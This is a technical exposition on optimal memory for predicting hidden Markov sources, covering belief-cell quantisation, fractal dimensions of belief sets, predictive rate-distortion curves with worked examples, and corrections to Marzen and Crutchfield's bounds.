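With m hidden states, a belief is a point with m coordinates that are at least zero and add up to 1. We divide the space into cubes of side e. Each cube that contains at least one belief is called a belief cell and becomes one memory state. To store a past, the predictor computes the belief that the past produces and keeps only the label of its cell. To forecast, it uses the average belief in that cell, weighted by how often each belief occurs.

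Merging nearby beliefs is safe because the probability of any future event is an average over hidden states:

P(event | past) = Σᵢ b(i) P(event | state i).

If two beliefs differ by at most e in every coordinate, the probabilities they assign to any future event differ by at most me/2, no matter how far ahead it is.

When a source has finitely many causal states, small enough boxes separate all of them, and grouping loses no predictive information. The Even Process needs two boxes. For the two-regime source, some box holds more than one belief however small the boxes are, and the memory needed for a given accuracy depends on how the number of occupied boxes grows as e shrinks.

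### Box-counting and information dimension

Let N(e) be the number of occupied boxes of side e. The box-counting dimension is the power at which this number grows:

dim₀ = lim log N(e) / log(1/e), as e goes to zero.

A finite set of points has dimension 0 and a line segment has dimension 1. The middle-thirds Cantor set, made by repeatedly deleting the middle third of every interval, needs 2ⁿ boxes of side 3⁻ⁿ to cover it, so its dimension is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63.

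Counting boxes gives a rarely visited box the same weight as a common one. The information dimension uses the entropy of the box label instead:

dim₁ = lim H[box] / log(1/e).

Suppose a random point of the Cantor set falls in the left-hand piece with probability 0.9 at every stage. Each stage adds 0.469 bits of entropy, while log₂(1/e) rises by 1.585, so dim₁ is 0.30. The set still has dim₀ = 0.63. Since H[R] ≤ log₂ K, dim₁ is never larger than dim₀.

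For small e, then, the box memory has

K ~ (1/e)^dim₀ and H[R] ≈ dim₁ log(1/e).

Marzen and Crutchfield note that neither dimension can exceed m. Jurgens and Crutchfield point out that the limit is actually m − 1, because the coordinates of a belief add up to 1, so the last one is redundant.

### The bounds of Marzen and Crutchfield

To turn box sizes into accuracy, Marzen and Crutchfield argue that the lost future information d falls at least about as fast as e. Substituting d for e gives

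K ~ (1/d)^dim₀ and H[R] ≈ dim₁ log(1/d).

These have the same form as the window results, where the exponents were h₀/λ and h/λ. A designer can choose either kind of memory, so the best memory of all, marked with a star, needs no more than the cheaper one:

K* ≲ (1/d)^min(h₀/λ, dim₀)

H* ≲ min(h/λ, dim₁) × log(1/d)

They estimated dim₀ for three sources, each with three hidden states. They generated 10,000 beliefs for the first source and 30,000 for each of the others, counted the occupied boxes N(e) for side lengths e from 1 down to 1/300, and fitted a straight line to log N(e) against log(1/e).

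| Source | Estimated dim₀ |
|---|---|
| A emits 0 and moves to C; B emits 1 and moves to A or B; C emits 1 and moves to A, B or C | 0.3 |
| Each state emits its own symbol with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with 0.2; it stays put with probability 0.7 | 1.8 |
| The same, but staying put with probability 0.9 | 1.9 |

The last two are close to the upper limit of 2. With an exponent of 1.8, cutting the permitted loss tenfold multiplies the bound on the number of states by 63.

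The estimated dimension of 0.3 cannot be right as a limit. In that source only state A emits a 0, and A always moves to C, so after a 0 the observer knows the source is in C. From then on the belief depends only on how many 1s have followed. Using the published probabilities, we find that the probability assigned to C runs 1, 0.333, 0.167, 0.095 and so on, shrinking by a factor that approaches 2/3. Because these beliefs converge exponentially fast, the number of occupied boxes of side e grows only like log(1/e), and the box-counting dimension is zero. The slope of this count on a log-log plot is about 1/ln(1/e), which is 0.29 at e = 1/30 and falls to zero very slowly as e shrinks. A fit that stops at e = 1/300 can therefore easily give a small positive dimension. This source belongs with those that have countably many predictive states, which behave differently.

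Marzen and Crutchfield conclude that boxes can beat windows in many situations. They do not give the window exponents for these three sources, so the examples do not test that conclusion.

### A gap in the proof

The proof that d falls like e starts with a finite horizon. Two beliefs in one box give similar probabilities to the next T symbols, and distributions that are close have similar entropies. For an alphabet of A symbols, this bounds the information lost about those T symbols by

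H_b(√m e/2) + (e T log₂ A)/2 bits,

where H_b(p) is the entropy of an event of probability p.

The second term grows with T, and lost future information concerns an infinite future, so for a fixed box size the bound becomes infinite and uninformative. Marzen and Crutchfield therefore let e go to zero with T fixed, and then let T grow. Reversing the order of the two limits is legitimate if the convergence is uniform, meaning here that one box size works for every T. They offer what they call a "plausibility argument" for uniformity, which is that the first term dominates once e is small enough. But it dominates only when log(1/e) is large compared with T, so the boxes have to shrink exponentially as T grows, whereas uniform convergence requires a box size that does not depend on T.

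Two smaller errors can be fixed without undermining the result. The published bound includes an extra factor, the probability of landing in a box that holds exactly one belief. Grouping loses nothing in such a box, so the factor should be the probability of landing in a box that holds more than one. The surrounding discussion of countable sources makes sense only with this correction. The proof also uses the diagonal of the cube, √m e, where it needs the sum of the coordinate differences, which can reach m e.

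### A bound with no horizon in it

The conclusion survives, because a different argument avoids the horizon altogether. This argument is ours, not Marzen and Crutchfield's.

Let S be the hidden state that will emit the next symbol, and R the stored box. By the data processing inequality, the past carries no more information about the future than about S. This remains true when R is known:

I[past; future | R] ≤ I[past; S | R].

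The left side is the lost future information. The right side involves the hidden state S at only one moment, so it does not depend on the horizon. The distribution of S is the exact belief b given the past, and the box average b̄ given only the box. The right side is therefore the average of D(b‖b̄), the relative entropy from a belief to its box average.

Relative entropy never exceeds the chi-squared distance, an inequality that Feng and Meng also use in their bounds for generated sequences:

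D(b‖b̄) ≤ Σᵢ (b(i) − b̄(i))² / b̄(i) nats.

Averaging over the beliefs in a box turns each numerator into the variance of one coordinate. Inside the box that coordinate lies between some a ≥ 0 and a + e. A variable confined to such an interval, with mean b̄(i), has a variance of at most (b̄(i) − a)(a + e − b̄(i)). The first factor is at most b̄(i) and the second is at most e, so each term of the sum is at most e. Hence

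lost future information ≤ m e nats.

This confirms the exponents dim₀ and dim₁ without any exchange of limits, and it gives a constant. For any source with two hidden states and a permitted loss of 0.01 bits (0.0069 nats), boxes of side 0.00346 are small enough, and 289 of them cover every possible belief. For the same sources and the same 0.01 bits, the general guarantee for windows required 100 symbols, which means 2¹⁰⁰ words for a binary alphabet. That guarantee also covers only the next symbol, while the boxes limit the loss over the whole future, however slowly the source mixes.

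The advantage comes from knowing the source. The predictor needs the exact belief when it chooses a box. A later section covers the problem of computing that belief from a stored box and a new symbol.

### Loss of order e squared

The bound me is pessimistic when no belief comes close to zero. If every coordinate of every belief is at least c, then each variance is at most e²/4 and each denominator at least c, so

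lost future information ≤ m e² / (4c) nats.

Halving the boxes now cuts the bound to a quarter. A loss of d allows boxes with a side of order √d, and the exponents halve:

K ~ (1/d)^(dim₀/2) and H[R] ≈ (dim₁/2) log(1/d).

The condition is easy to check because an updated belief is a weighted average of the rows of the transition table, so its coordinates cannot fall below the smallest transition probability. That probability is 0.15 in the source with estimated dimension 1.8 and 0.05 in the source with estimated dimension 1.9. If the dimension estimates are good, the exponents for the number of states are about 0.9 and 0.95.

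Merging beliefs near zero can actually cause a larger loss. Suppose the box from 0 to e holds just two equally common beliefs, 0 and e. Merging them loses about (e/2) ln 2 nats, which is linear in e. One past rules out a hidden state and the other gives it a small chance, and the average belief differs from both by a large ratio.

The remedy is to make the cells narrower near the edges. With two hidden states the belief is a single number u, and the chi-squared bound for a cell reduces to its variance divided by ū(1 − ū). Write the ends of the cell as sin²α and sin²β. The bound is then at most sin²(β − α). To see this, clear the denominator in

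(ū − sin²α)(sin²β − ū) ≤ sin²(β − α) × ū(1 − ū),

which leaves a quadratic in ū whose discriminant is exactly zero, so the inequality always holds. Cutting the range of u at sin²(πj/2K), for j = 1, …, K − 1, gives K cells that all have the same β − α. Therefore

lost future information ≤ sin²(π/2K) < 2.5/K² nats

for every source with two hidden states, including those whose beliefs reach 0 or 1. A loss of 0.01 bits now takes 19 cells instead of 289.

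For more hidden states a published theorem does the same job. Kartowsky and Tal (2017), in *Greedy-Merge Degrading has Optimal Power-Law*, studied a noisy communication channel with so many possible outputs that a receiver has to merge them. Merging outputs loses information about the input. If the input is the hidden state and the output is the past, this is the problem of choosing belief cells. They proved that K well-chosen cells lose at most a constant times K^(−2/(m−1)) nats, where the constant depends only on m. The number of outputs does not matter, so the result covers pasts of any length. It follows that

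K ~ (1/d)^((m−1)/2)

is enough for any source with m hidden states, whether or not its beliefs touch zero. This exponent is half the ceiling on dim₀, and for channels in general it cannot improve, because earlier work constructed some that lose this much with any choice of cells.

The theorem's constant is large, about 1,270 when m is 2, compared with the 2.5 above. Its exponent also uses m − 1 even when the set of beliefs is sparse enough to allow the smaller dim₀, so the theorem gives little information about a source such as the two-regime one.

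The proof gives a practical method that starts with a long list of outputs and repeatedly merges the pair whose merger loses the least information. Kartowsky and Tal show that this greedy method is not always best. In their example, it loses 0.16 nats when reducing four outputs to two, while the best grouping loses 0.13.

### Boxes against windows in the two-regime source

For the two-regime source the dimensions follow from the slopes of the two update functions. Differentiating either function gives

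slope = 0.054 / p²,

where p is the probability that the observer gave to the symbol before seeing it. After a long run of 1s, another 1 has p = 0.73 and shrinks nearby differences in belief to about a tenth. A 0 at that point has p = 0.27 and shrinks them only to about 0.7. Surprising symbols thus leave the beliefs more spread out.

Jurgens and Crutchfield show that for two hidden states, when the ranges of the update functions do not overlap, dim₁ is the entropy rate divided by the average rate of contraction. Taking logarithms of the slope, the average contraction is log₂(1/0.054) − 2h, because the average of −log₂ p is h. That is 4.211 − 1.767 = 2.444 bits per symbol, so

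dim₁ = 0.8835 / 2.444 = 0.36.

The box-counting dimension requires Bowen's equation, a standard tool for sets of this kind, which *Typical absolute continuity for classes of dynamically defined measures* (2021) sets out. Take the intervals that contain the beliefs after each word of length L, raise their widths to a power s, and add them up. The dimension is the s at which this total neither grows nor shrinks as L increases. Going from two intervals to four gives s = 0.547, and going from four to eight gives 0.542. Solving for the limit numerically gives

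dim₀ = 0.54.

The difference between 0.54 and 0.36 is large because the wide intervals follow surprising symbols. These intervals take many boxes to cover, but the source seldom visits them.

Combined with the window rate λ, these dimensions give the following exponents.

| Memory measure | Windows | Boxes, loss of order e | Boxes, loss of order e² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states K | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
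| Entropy H[R] | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

For this source, boxes need slightly fewer states than windows and clearly less entropy. Reducing the loss by a factor of a thousand requires about 2.4 more bits of entropy with windows and 1.8 with boxes. These results use the squared bound for boxes, which applies because beliefs in this source always stay between 0.218 and 0.782. Under the linear bound of Marzen and Crutchfield, windows do better on both measures, and the combined formula would favor them over boxes. That bound is linear in the spread of beliefs within a box, whereas the rate λ describes how the loss of a window actually falls, and that loss is already of the order of the squared spread of beliefs within the window.

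Exponents describe the limit of very small loss, so it is worth looking at actual cells. Boxes of side 1/4 put pasts ending in 00, 10, 01 and 11 into four separate cells, so this box memory is the same as remembering two symbols. Boxes of side 1/20 start to differ from windows. Among pasts ending in 1, the occupied boxes are:

- 0.60–0.65, which holds the pasts ending in 001;
- 0.65–0.70, which holds those ending in 0101;
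- 0.70–0.75, which holds those ending in 1101;
- 0.75–0.80, which holds everything ending in 11.

Pasts ending in 0 give the mirror image, for eight cells in all. Cells are defined by the last four symbols where the older ones still matter, and by only the last two elsewhere.

The table also includes a memory built by greedy merging, which starts with the eight windows of three symbols and at each step makes the merger that adds the least loss. It first joins 011 with 111, then 100 with 000, leaving six states.

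| Memory | States | Entropy | One-step excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two symbols, or boxes of side 1/4 | 4 | 1.89 bits | 0.0007 bits |
| Three-symbol windows after two mergers | 6 | 2.18 bits | 0.00012 bits |
| Boxes of side 1/20 | 8 | 2.29 bits | 0.00009 bits |
| Last three symbols | 8 | 2.78 bits | 0.00005 bits |

With eight states each, windows predict better than boxes. The boxes use two states for the pasts ending in 0101 and 1101, which together occur less than 6 per cent of the time, but do not divide the pasts ending in 11, which occur 35 per cent of the time. This uneven division also makes their entropy half a bit lower than that of the windows. A mixture of two- and three-symbol windows with an entropy of 2.29 bits would lose about 0.0004 bits, roughly four times as much as the boxes. Even at this small size, the results are as the exponents suggest, with windows and boxes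 close when compared by number of states and boxes better when compared by entropy.

Both bounds are far above the actual loss. For boxes with side 1/20, the linear bound on the loss over the whole future is 0.14 bits, and the squared bound, using this source's limits, is 0.005 bits. Computing the relative entropies directly gives a loss of at most 0.00015 bits, because most beliefs within a box lie in a narrow part of it.

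For these eight cells, the current cell and the next symbol always determine the next cell. This does not hold for boxes in general.

### When updates overlap

The calculation of dim₁ relied on the two update functions having separate ranges. If the ranges overlap, two different pasts can arrive at the same belief, and counting symbol sequences overstates how many beliefs there are. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, introduced a correction. The ambiguity rate is the average uncertainty about the previous belief and symbol that remains once the new belief is known. For a source with two hidden states,

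dim₁ = (entropy rate − ambiguity rate) / average contraction rate.

The ambiguity rate is zero for the two-regime source, since the exact belief determines every past symbol. For a source with finitely many causal states, the ambiguity rate equals the entropy rate and the dimension is zero. For sources with more than two hidden states, the corrected formula is a conjecture.

The correction can be large. The sources with estimated dimensions of 1.8 and 1.9 belong to a family that Jurgens and Crutchfield surveyed. At one parameter setting in this family, every hidden state emits all three symbols equally often, so the output is pure noise and a single state is enough for optimal prediction. If the hidden states also persist strongly, the uncorrected formula still gives this source a dimension of 2.

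The true dimension can be high near such a setting, even though there is almost nothing to predict. The two-regime source is an example when its alarm is much less reliable. *Typical absolute continuity for classes of dynamically defined measures* proves that for error rates near 1/2, and for almost every switching probability in a band around 0.225, the beliefs spread out smoothly enough to have a probability density. The information dimension is then 1, the highest possible with two hidden states. With an error rate of 0.45, however, all the beliefs lie between 0.44 and 0.56, and the probability of a 1 on the next step stays between 0.494 and 0.506. A single-state machine that always forecasts 1/2 loses at most 0.0001 bits per symbol. The dimension starts to determine how much memory is needed only when the permitted loss is smaller than that.

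## The best trade-off between stored information and prediction

Windows and belief cells are only two ways of choosing what to store. To judge them, we need to know how well the best possible memory would do. Rate-distortion theory lets us calculate this when we measure memory by I[past; R], the information that the stored state R carries about the past. This is the smallest of the three measures, so a lower limit on it is also a lower limit on the other two, whatever the design.

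### Rate-distortion theory

Claude Shannon developed rate-distortion theory for messages that may arrive with some errors. An encoder replaces each block of n source symbols with one of M codewords, and a decoder turns the codeword back into n estimates. The rate is (log₂ M)/n bits per symbol. A penalty d(x, x̂) measures the harm of receiving x̂ when the source produced x, and the average penalty is the distortion. The rate-distortion function, rate(D), is the lowest rate at which codes with long enough blocks can keep the distortion at or below D.

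Nobody can search all the codebooks, because their number explodes with the block length. Shannon proved that minimising an information gives the same answer:

rate(D) = min I[X; X̂], over all P(x̂|x) with an average penalty of at most D.

Suppose the source is a fair coin and the receiver accepts errors in 10 per cent of tosses. The best P(x̂|x) flips each toss with probability 1/10, so the rate is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per toss. A code can therefore store 1,000 tosses in about 531 bits with about 100 errors. Storing 800 tosses exactly and guessing the rest also gives about 100 errors but takes 800 bits. The shorter code works only for long blocks, because a code for a single toss has to use either a whole bit or nothing.

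### The predictive form

For prediction, the source's output is the whole past and the codeword is the stored state R. The penalty for storing a past as r is the relative entropy from the true law of the future, given that past, to the law given r. Its average is the lost future information, I[past; future | R]. The predictive rate-distortion function is therefore

rate(d) = min I[past; R], over all P(r|past) with lost future information of at most d.

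The minimum covers random rules as well as fixed ones, and randomness helps. Flipping the stored symbol of the two-regime source with probability 1/10 does nothing for a single machine, but it does help by this measure:

| What the memory holds | I[past; R] | Information about the future | Lost future information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.125 bits |
| The last symbol with probability 0.531, otherwise a blank | 0.531 bits | 0.062 bits | 0.063 bits |
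| The last symbol, flipped with probability 1/10 | 0.531 bits | 0.074 bits | 0.051 bits |
| The last symbol | 1 bit | 0.117 bits | 0.008 bits |

To trace the curve, one maximises a single objective for each value of a parameter β:

L = I[R; future] − (1/β) I[past; R]

This is the information bottleneck, a method that compresses one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), Creutzig and colleagues built on it to propose the past-future information bottleneck, which applies it to the past and future. At the optimum for a given value of the parameter β, one more bit of prediction requires β more bits of storage, so the slope of the curve at that point is −β.

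If β is below 1, the best memory stores nothing. R can carry no more information about the future than about the past, so L is at most (1 − 1/β) I[past; R], which is negative whenever the memory stores anything. *Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) proved that the optimal states become the causal states as β goes to infinity. Storing the causal states exactly requires C bits, so the curve ends at a rate of C, where the loss is zero.

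### The update equations

Setting the derivative of L to zero, with the probabilities for each past adding up to 1, gives three equations that the best memory must satisfy:

P(r|past) = P(r) e^(−β D(past, r)) / Z(past)

P(r) = Σ P(past) P(r|past), summed over pasts

P(future|r) = Σ P(future|past) P(past|r), summed over pasts

Here D(past, r) is the penalty in nats, and Z(past) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The top equation assigns each past mostly to the states that forecast its future well, and does so more strictly as β grows. The other two recompute how often the memory is in each state and what that state forecasts.

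Since each equation depends on the others, the algorithm solves them by repetition:

1. Choose β, a number of memory states, and a random rule P(r|past).
2. Compute P(r) and P(future|r) from that rule.
3. Use them in the top equation to get a new rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rule stops changing, then record its rate and loss as one point.
5. Start again from other random rules, keep the result with the largest L, and move to the next β.

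Step 5 matters because the repetition can stop at a rule that is only locally best. Marzen and Crutchfield used 500 random starts with 300 rounds each. When the resulting curve was not monotonic, they increased this to 5,000 starts with 500 rounds each.

A reduced version of the two-regime source is small enough to do by hand. Let the past be the last two symbols, the future be the next symbol alone, and the memory have two states that forecast a 1 with probabilities f and 1 − f. For a past after which the true probability of a 1 is p, the top equation becomes

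P(first state | past) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − f)/f)^(β(2p − 1)))

We set β = 10 and start from the rule that stores the last symbol, which gives f = 0.692. Pasts ending in 0 mirror those in the table.

| Round | Chance of the first state after 11 (p = 0.722) | After 01 (p = 0.625) | New forecast f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0.692 |
| 1 | 0.973 | 0.883 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 0.962 | 0.861 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.959 | 0.854 | 0.668 |
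| Limit | 0.956 | 0.851 | 0.667 |

The final memory stores 0.63 bits about the past and provides 0.082 of the 0.116 bits that two symbols can give about the next symbol. It is noisier after 01, where the forecast is closer to 1/2 and a mistake worsens the prediction less.

Below β = 6.4, the forecasts move to 1/2 and the memory stores nothing. Using the whole past and the whole future lowers this threshold only to about 6.0. For this source, then, a memory must store at least about six bits for each bit of predictive information.

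### Causal compression

Pasts and futures are infinitely long, so the usual method cuts both to a fixed length. Marzen and Crutchfield put the practical limit at a table of 100,000 rows and 100,000 columns, which allows 16 binary symbols on each side, and noted that most calculations used fewer than five. They proved that no cut is necessary when the causal states are known.

A memory gains nothing by storing details of the past beyond its causal state S⁺. The information it stores splits into two parts:

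I[past; R] = I[S⁺; R] + I[past; R | S⁺]

Suppose we replace R with a fresh random draw that depends only on the causal state, with the same probabilities P(r|S⁺). Once S⁺ is known, the rest of the past does not help predict the future, so the new memory predicts as well as R. It also has none of the second part, so the best memory depends on the past only through S⁺.

The same argument applies to the future. Reverse-time causal states, S⁻, group futures that give the same probabilities for the past, so S⁻ contains everything in the future that a memory of the past could predict. The original problem therefore has the same solution as the smaller problem of compressing S⁺ while keeping as much information as possible about S⁻. The three update equations carry over with S⁺ in place of the past and S⁻ in place of the future.

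For the two-regime source, S⁺ is the belief u. S⁻ is the corresponding probability v that regime 1 emits the next symbol, given that symbol and all later ones. Since the regimes are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(past, future) / [P(past) P(future)] = 1 + (2u − 1)(2v − 1)

Two numbers between 0 and 1 thus replace two infinite strings.

S⁺ and S⁻ are still continuous, though, and the algorithm needs a table with one row for each value of S⁺ and one column for each value of S⁻. If a source has infinitely many causal states, one must first truncate them to a finite list. Marzen and Crutchfield argue that a finite machine can approximate the curve to any accuracy, but they leave open how an error in the machine affects the curve.

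If the truncation only merges forward causal states, it cannot lower the computed rate, because every memory built from the merged states is also a memory of the past. The computed curve also cannot reach a loss below the loss from merging. Merging into the eight belief cells of width 1/20 loses at most 0.00015 bits, so these cells are a reasonable starting list for losses well above that. Shortening the future as well is riskier, because it reduces the information there is to predict.

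Even when the causal states are known, computing the joint distribution of S⁺ and S⁻ typically takes time exponential in the number of causal states, and the optimisation is NP-hard.

### Four worked curves

**The Even Process.** The forward state records whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd, and the reverse state records the same for the 1s before the next 0. The total between two 0s is always even, so each state determines the other, and every bit stored about S⁺ is a bit about S⁻. The curve is the straight line

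rate(d) = E − d

from 0.918 bits of storage with no loss to no storage with a loss of 0.918 bits. Below β = 1 the best memory has one state, and above it the best memory has both causal states. At β = 1 every rule for storing S⁺ does equally well. Still and colleagues found the same diagonal for the repeating sequence 0011, where a memory of one bit captures exactly one of the two predictable bits. The diagonal is the best ratio of prediction to storage that any source can offer, but it leaves no cheap approximation to look for.

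Calculations on short windows obscure these results. Marzen and Crutchfield ran the algorithm on windows of two to five symbols and got curved lines, rates that were much too high, and several false transitions above β = 1. An earlier calculation by Still and colleagues used three past symbols and two future ones. They report that it captured 0.292 bits, and the exact word probabilities give the same value. This is 32 per cent of the excess entropy of 0.918 bits, not the 27 per cent that Marzen and Crutchfield state. The calculation also produced three states instead of two. The extra state represents an observer who has seen only 1s and cannot yet tell whether the current run of 1s has odd or even length.

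**The Random Insertion Process.** This source has three forward causal states, with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, and four reverse ones. One forward state always goes with one particular reverse state. The other two forward states lead half the time to a reverse state that tells them apart and half the time to one they share. Storing which of those two occurred therefore returns half a bit of prediction per bit. It follows that the curve has two straight pieces:

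- the first 0.97 bits of storage give 0.97 bits of prediction;
- the next 0.55 bits give only 0.28 more.

This agrees with the jumps that Marzen and Crutchfield found at β = 1 and β = 2. For the process run backwards, they found transitions at β = 1, 2 and 5. The backward process also needs more memory for exact prediction, 1.85 bits compared with 1.52, although their text swaps the two figures. The forward and backward curves look alike until the loss falls below about 0.1 bits, so the direction of time matters mainly for accurate prediction.

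The Simple Nonunifilar Source has two states and always emits a 1 after a 0. Each of its causal states corresponds to a number of 1s since the last 0, so there are infinitely many. Marzen and Crutchfield replaced them with a 10-state machine built from pasts and futures of ten symbols. When each of the source's choices is equally likely to go either way, only about 0.6 per cent of pasts have ten or more 1s since the last 0, so truncating to ten symbols discards little.

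At low rates, the result is almost the same as a calculation with one past symbol and one future symbol. As β rises, the 10-state curve keeps adding states, whereas the one-symbol calculation makes a single transition and then stops. Using one symbol therefore loses little for rough prediction, but it badly underestimates the memory that accurate prediction requires.

**The tent map.** A tent map stretches the interval from 0 to 1 and folds it back on itself, here with a slope of about 1.77. Writing 0 when the point is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right half gives a chaotic binary sequence. It has four causal states, but no finite window predicts it exactly. The best memory changes with β as follows:

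| β | States in the best memory |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | one |
| 1.9 | A, and a mixture of C and D |
| 3.1 | A, B, and a mixture of C and D |
| very large | A, B, C and D |

Marzen and Crutchfield summarise the order in which the states are discovered as A, B, C, D. The curve ranks the states by how much they reveal about the whole future. Ranking them by how certain the next symbol is would put C ahead of B, so a memory designed for one-step accuracy could reasonably keep different states.

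### The curve when statistical complexity is infinite

For every source with finite E, a loss of E requires no storage, so rate(E) = 0. As the loss approaches zero, the rate approaches C, so it grows without bound if C is infinite. We can work out in two steps how fast it grows for the two-regime source.

The first step turns lost future information into an ordinary squared error. Let V be the mean squared error of the best guess of the belief u from the stored state. The forecast is 0.1 + 0.8u, so its mean squared error is 0.64V, and by Pinsker's inequality the loss on the next symbol alone is at least 1.28V nats. The chi-squared bound behind the belief cells gives a limit in the other direction. Since u stays between 0.218 and 0.782,

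1.28 V ≤ lost future information ≤ 5.9 V, in nats.

The two losses therefore differ by at most a constant factor, and a constant factor only adds a constant to a logarithm.

The second step is to find how much information a squared error of V requires. It is enough to store the label of the box of side √V that contains u. The entropy of this label is about dim₁ log(1/√V) = (dim₁/2) log(1/V), where dim₁ is the information dimension of the beliefs.

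No memory can do much better. If a memory guesses u with a mean squared error of V, the number of boxes by which the guess misses has a mean square of at most 4. A whole number with a mean square of at most 4 has an entropy of at most 3.1 bits, so the memory must store at least the label's entropy minus 3.1 bits.

Kawabata and Dembo (1994), in *The rate-distortion dimension of sets and measures*, proved the general result for squared error, that the rate-distortion dimension equals the information dimension. They defined the rate-distortion dimension as twice the limit of rate(V)/log(1/V) as V goes to zero. Geiger and Koch (2017), in *On the Information Dimension of Stochastic Processes*, give the Gaussian case, where rate(V) = ½ log(σ²/V) and the dimension is 1, as expected for a variable spread smoothly along a line.

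Putting the two steps together gives

rate(d) ≈ (dim₁/2) log₂(1/d) = 0.18 log₂(1/d) bits.

We derived this result ourselves, except for Kawabata and Dembo's theorem. The derivation extends to any source whose beliefs stay at least a fixed distance from zero, provided that different distributions over the hidden states always give different distributions over futures. Marzen and Crutchfield gave only an upper bound, with a slope of dim₁ instead of dim₁/2.

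Belief cells achieve exactly this slope of 0.18 when their loss is of order e², so to leading order no other way of storing the past, even a randomised one, can improve on their entropy. Windows are strictly worse, with a slope of 0.25. The same bound doesn't determine the smallest possible number of states, K, because it only shows that K is at least of order (1/d)^0.18, while the exponent for belief cells is 0.27.

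The extra storage needed per unit of prediction gained, β, grows roughly as dim₁/(2d), where d is the loss in nats. When the loss is 0.001 nats, reducing it slightly further takes about 180 units of storage for each unit of prediction gained.

Kawabata and Dembo also noted that the dimension depends on the probability distribution as well as the set when the set is a self-similar fractal. The slope of the curve for the two-regime source therefore depends on the information dimension of 0.36, not the box-counting dimension of 0.54.

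These results support a suggestion, repeated by Marzen and Crutchfield, to use the information dimension as a measure of complexity when C is infinite. It distinguishes between sources that all have infinite C, but a fair description also needs E, because with an unreliable alarm the two-regime source can have the steepest slope possible for two hidden states and still have almost nothing to predict.

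### The 2021 correction

Marzen and Crutchfield originally said that the curve separates achievable from unachievable sensors, where a sensor is a device that compresses the past under a limit on memory. Their 2021 correction to *Predictive Rate-Distortion for Infinite-Order Markov Processes*, the journal version of their work on causal compression, withdraws this claim for general penalties because the proof relied on the standard rate-distortion theorem, which does not apply.

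Shannon's theorem assumes a penalty d(x, x̂) that is fixed before anyone designs the code. The predictive version compares the true law of the future with P(future|r), which depends on which pasts the code assigns to r. If the penalty is relative entropy, P(future|r) is the best forecast from r, so letting the decoder choose its forecast freely, as the theorem does, gives the same minimum. With other penalties the two minima can differ. For example, if the penalty is the sum of absolute differences between probabilities, P(future|r), which averages the laws of the future over the pasts assigned to r, is generally not the best forecast for those pasts.

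The correction cites *To Code, or Not to Code*, in which Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli (2003) studied when a code that handles one symbol at a time can be as good as any code with long blocks. They showed that the distortion must match the rest of the system by equaling −log P(x|x̂), up to scaling and a term that depends only on the source symbol. Marzen and Crutchfield conclude that their objective describes an optimal communication system only when the distortion is a conditional entropy, and that this case is the predictive information bottleneck.

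Lost future information belongs to that case because it is the increase in the conditional entropy of the future when R replaces the past. The curves for the four examples and the slope for infinite C therefore remain valid. The reduction to causal states also remains valid, since it does not use Shannon's theorem, and it often works for other penalties too.

The word "achievable" still needs care. Even for lost future information, the theorem covers only many independent pasts stored together, not one predictor with one past. At a loss of 0.051 bits, the curve for the two-regime source lies at or below 0.531 bits, but a single machine with less than one bit of memory has only one state and loses the full 0.125. For a single machine the curve is a floor:

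rate(d) ≤ I[past; R] ≤ H[R] ≤ log₂ K.

The floor also does not account for updating the memory over time. Each point on the curve describes a rule for compressing a complete past, or its exact causal state, at one moment, but gives no rule for computing the next stored state from the present one and a new symbol. Marzen and Crutchfield warn that a machine built from these states will probably not be unifilar and may not generate the original process.

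## Updating a rounded belief state

A predictor that stores only a belief cell cannot always determine the next cell from the next symbol. In the two-regime source with boxes of side 1/10, the box from 0.6 to 0.7 contains the beliefs for pasts ending in 001, which lie between 0.629 and 0.642, and for pasts ending in 0101, which lie between 0.674 and 0.688. If the next symbol is 0, a past ending in 001 leads to a belief just below 0.3, while a past ending in 0101 leads to one above 0.31, which is in a different box.

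Keeping the exact belief alongside the box would solve this, but it would require unlimited memory. A finite machine has to be a recursive predictor, whose next memory state depends only on its current state and the new symbol.

### Rounding after every symbol

Feng and Meng build a recursive predictor by treating the stored belief as if it were exact. The machine holds one belief z from a finite list. When a symbol arrives, it does the following:

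1. Apply Bayes' rule and the switching probabilities to z, as in the exact update.
2. Convert the result to log-odds, log(z(i)/z(m)), for each hidden state i except the last, m.
3. Round each log-odds value to the nearest point of an evenly spaced grid, convert back to probabilities, and store the result.

One extra memory state holds the starting belief exactly. To forecast a future event, the machine averages the event's probability over the hidden states, weighted by z. Since there are finitely many stored beliefs and symbols, a designer can compute all the updates in advance and put them in a table.

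Each update now starts from a slightly wrong belief, and each rounding adds a new error. The construction works only if updates shrink old errors faster than rounding adds new ones.

### Hilbert distance and contraction

Feng and Meng measure errors by the Hilbert distance. For two beliefs u and w with no zero coordinates, it is

d(u, w) = maxᵢ log(u(i)/w(i)) − minᵢ log(u(i)/w(i)),

with natural logarithms. When there are two hidden states, this is the difference between the log-odds of the two beliefs. The beliefs 0.5 and 0.74 are 1.05 apart.

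The distance d(u, w) limits the forecast error for every event, however rare or far ahead. The probability of an event is an average over hidden states, so the ratio of the forecasts from u and w is a weighted average of the ratios u(i)/w(i) and lies between the smallest and largest of them. Because each belief adds up to 1, the smallest ratio is at most 1 and the largest is at least 1. The logarithm of the forecast ratio therefore cannot exceed d(u, w) in absolute value.

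Bayes' rule leaves the Hilbert distance unchanged when every hidden state can emit the symbol, because it multiplies u(i) and w(i) by the same likelihood, which cancels. The ordinary difference between two beliefs can grow. In the two-regime source, observing a 1 when the belief is near 0.22 multiplies a small difference by 1.2 before the possible switch shrinks it.

The switching step does the shrinking. *Exponential contractions and robustness for approximate Wonham filters* (2023) traces the underlying fact, that positive linear maps contract the Hilbert distance, to the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff. The distance after a step is at most κ times the distance before it, where

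κ = tanh(Δ/4) and Δ = log max [T(i→k) T(j→l)] / [T(i→l) T(j→k)].

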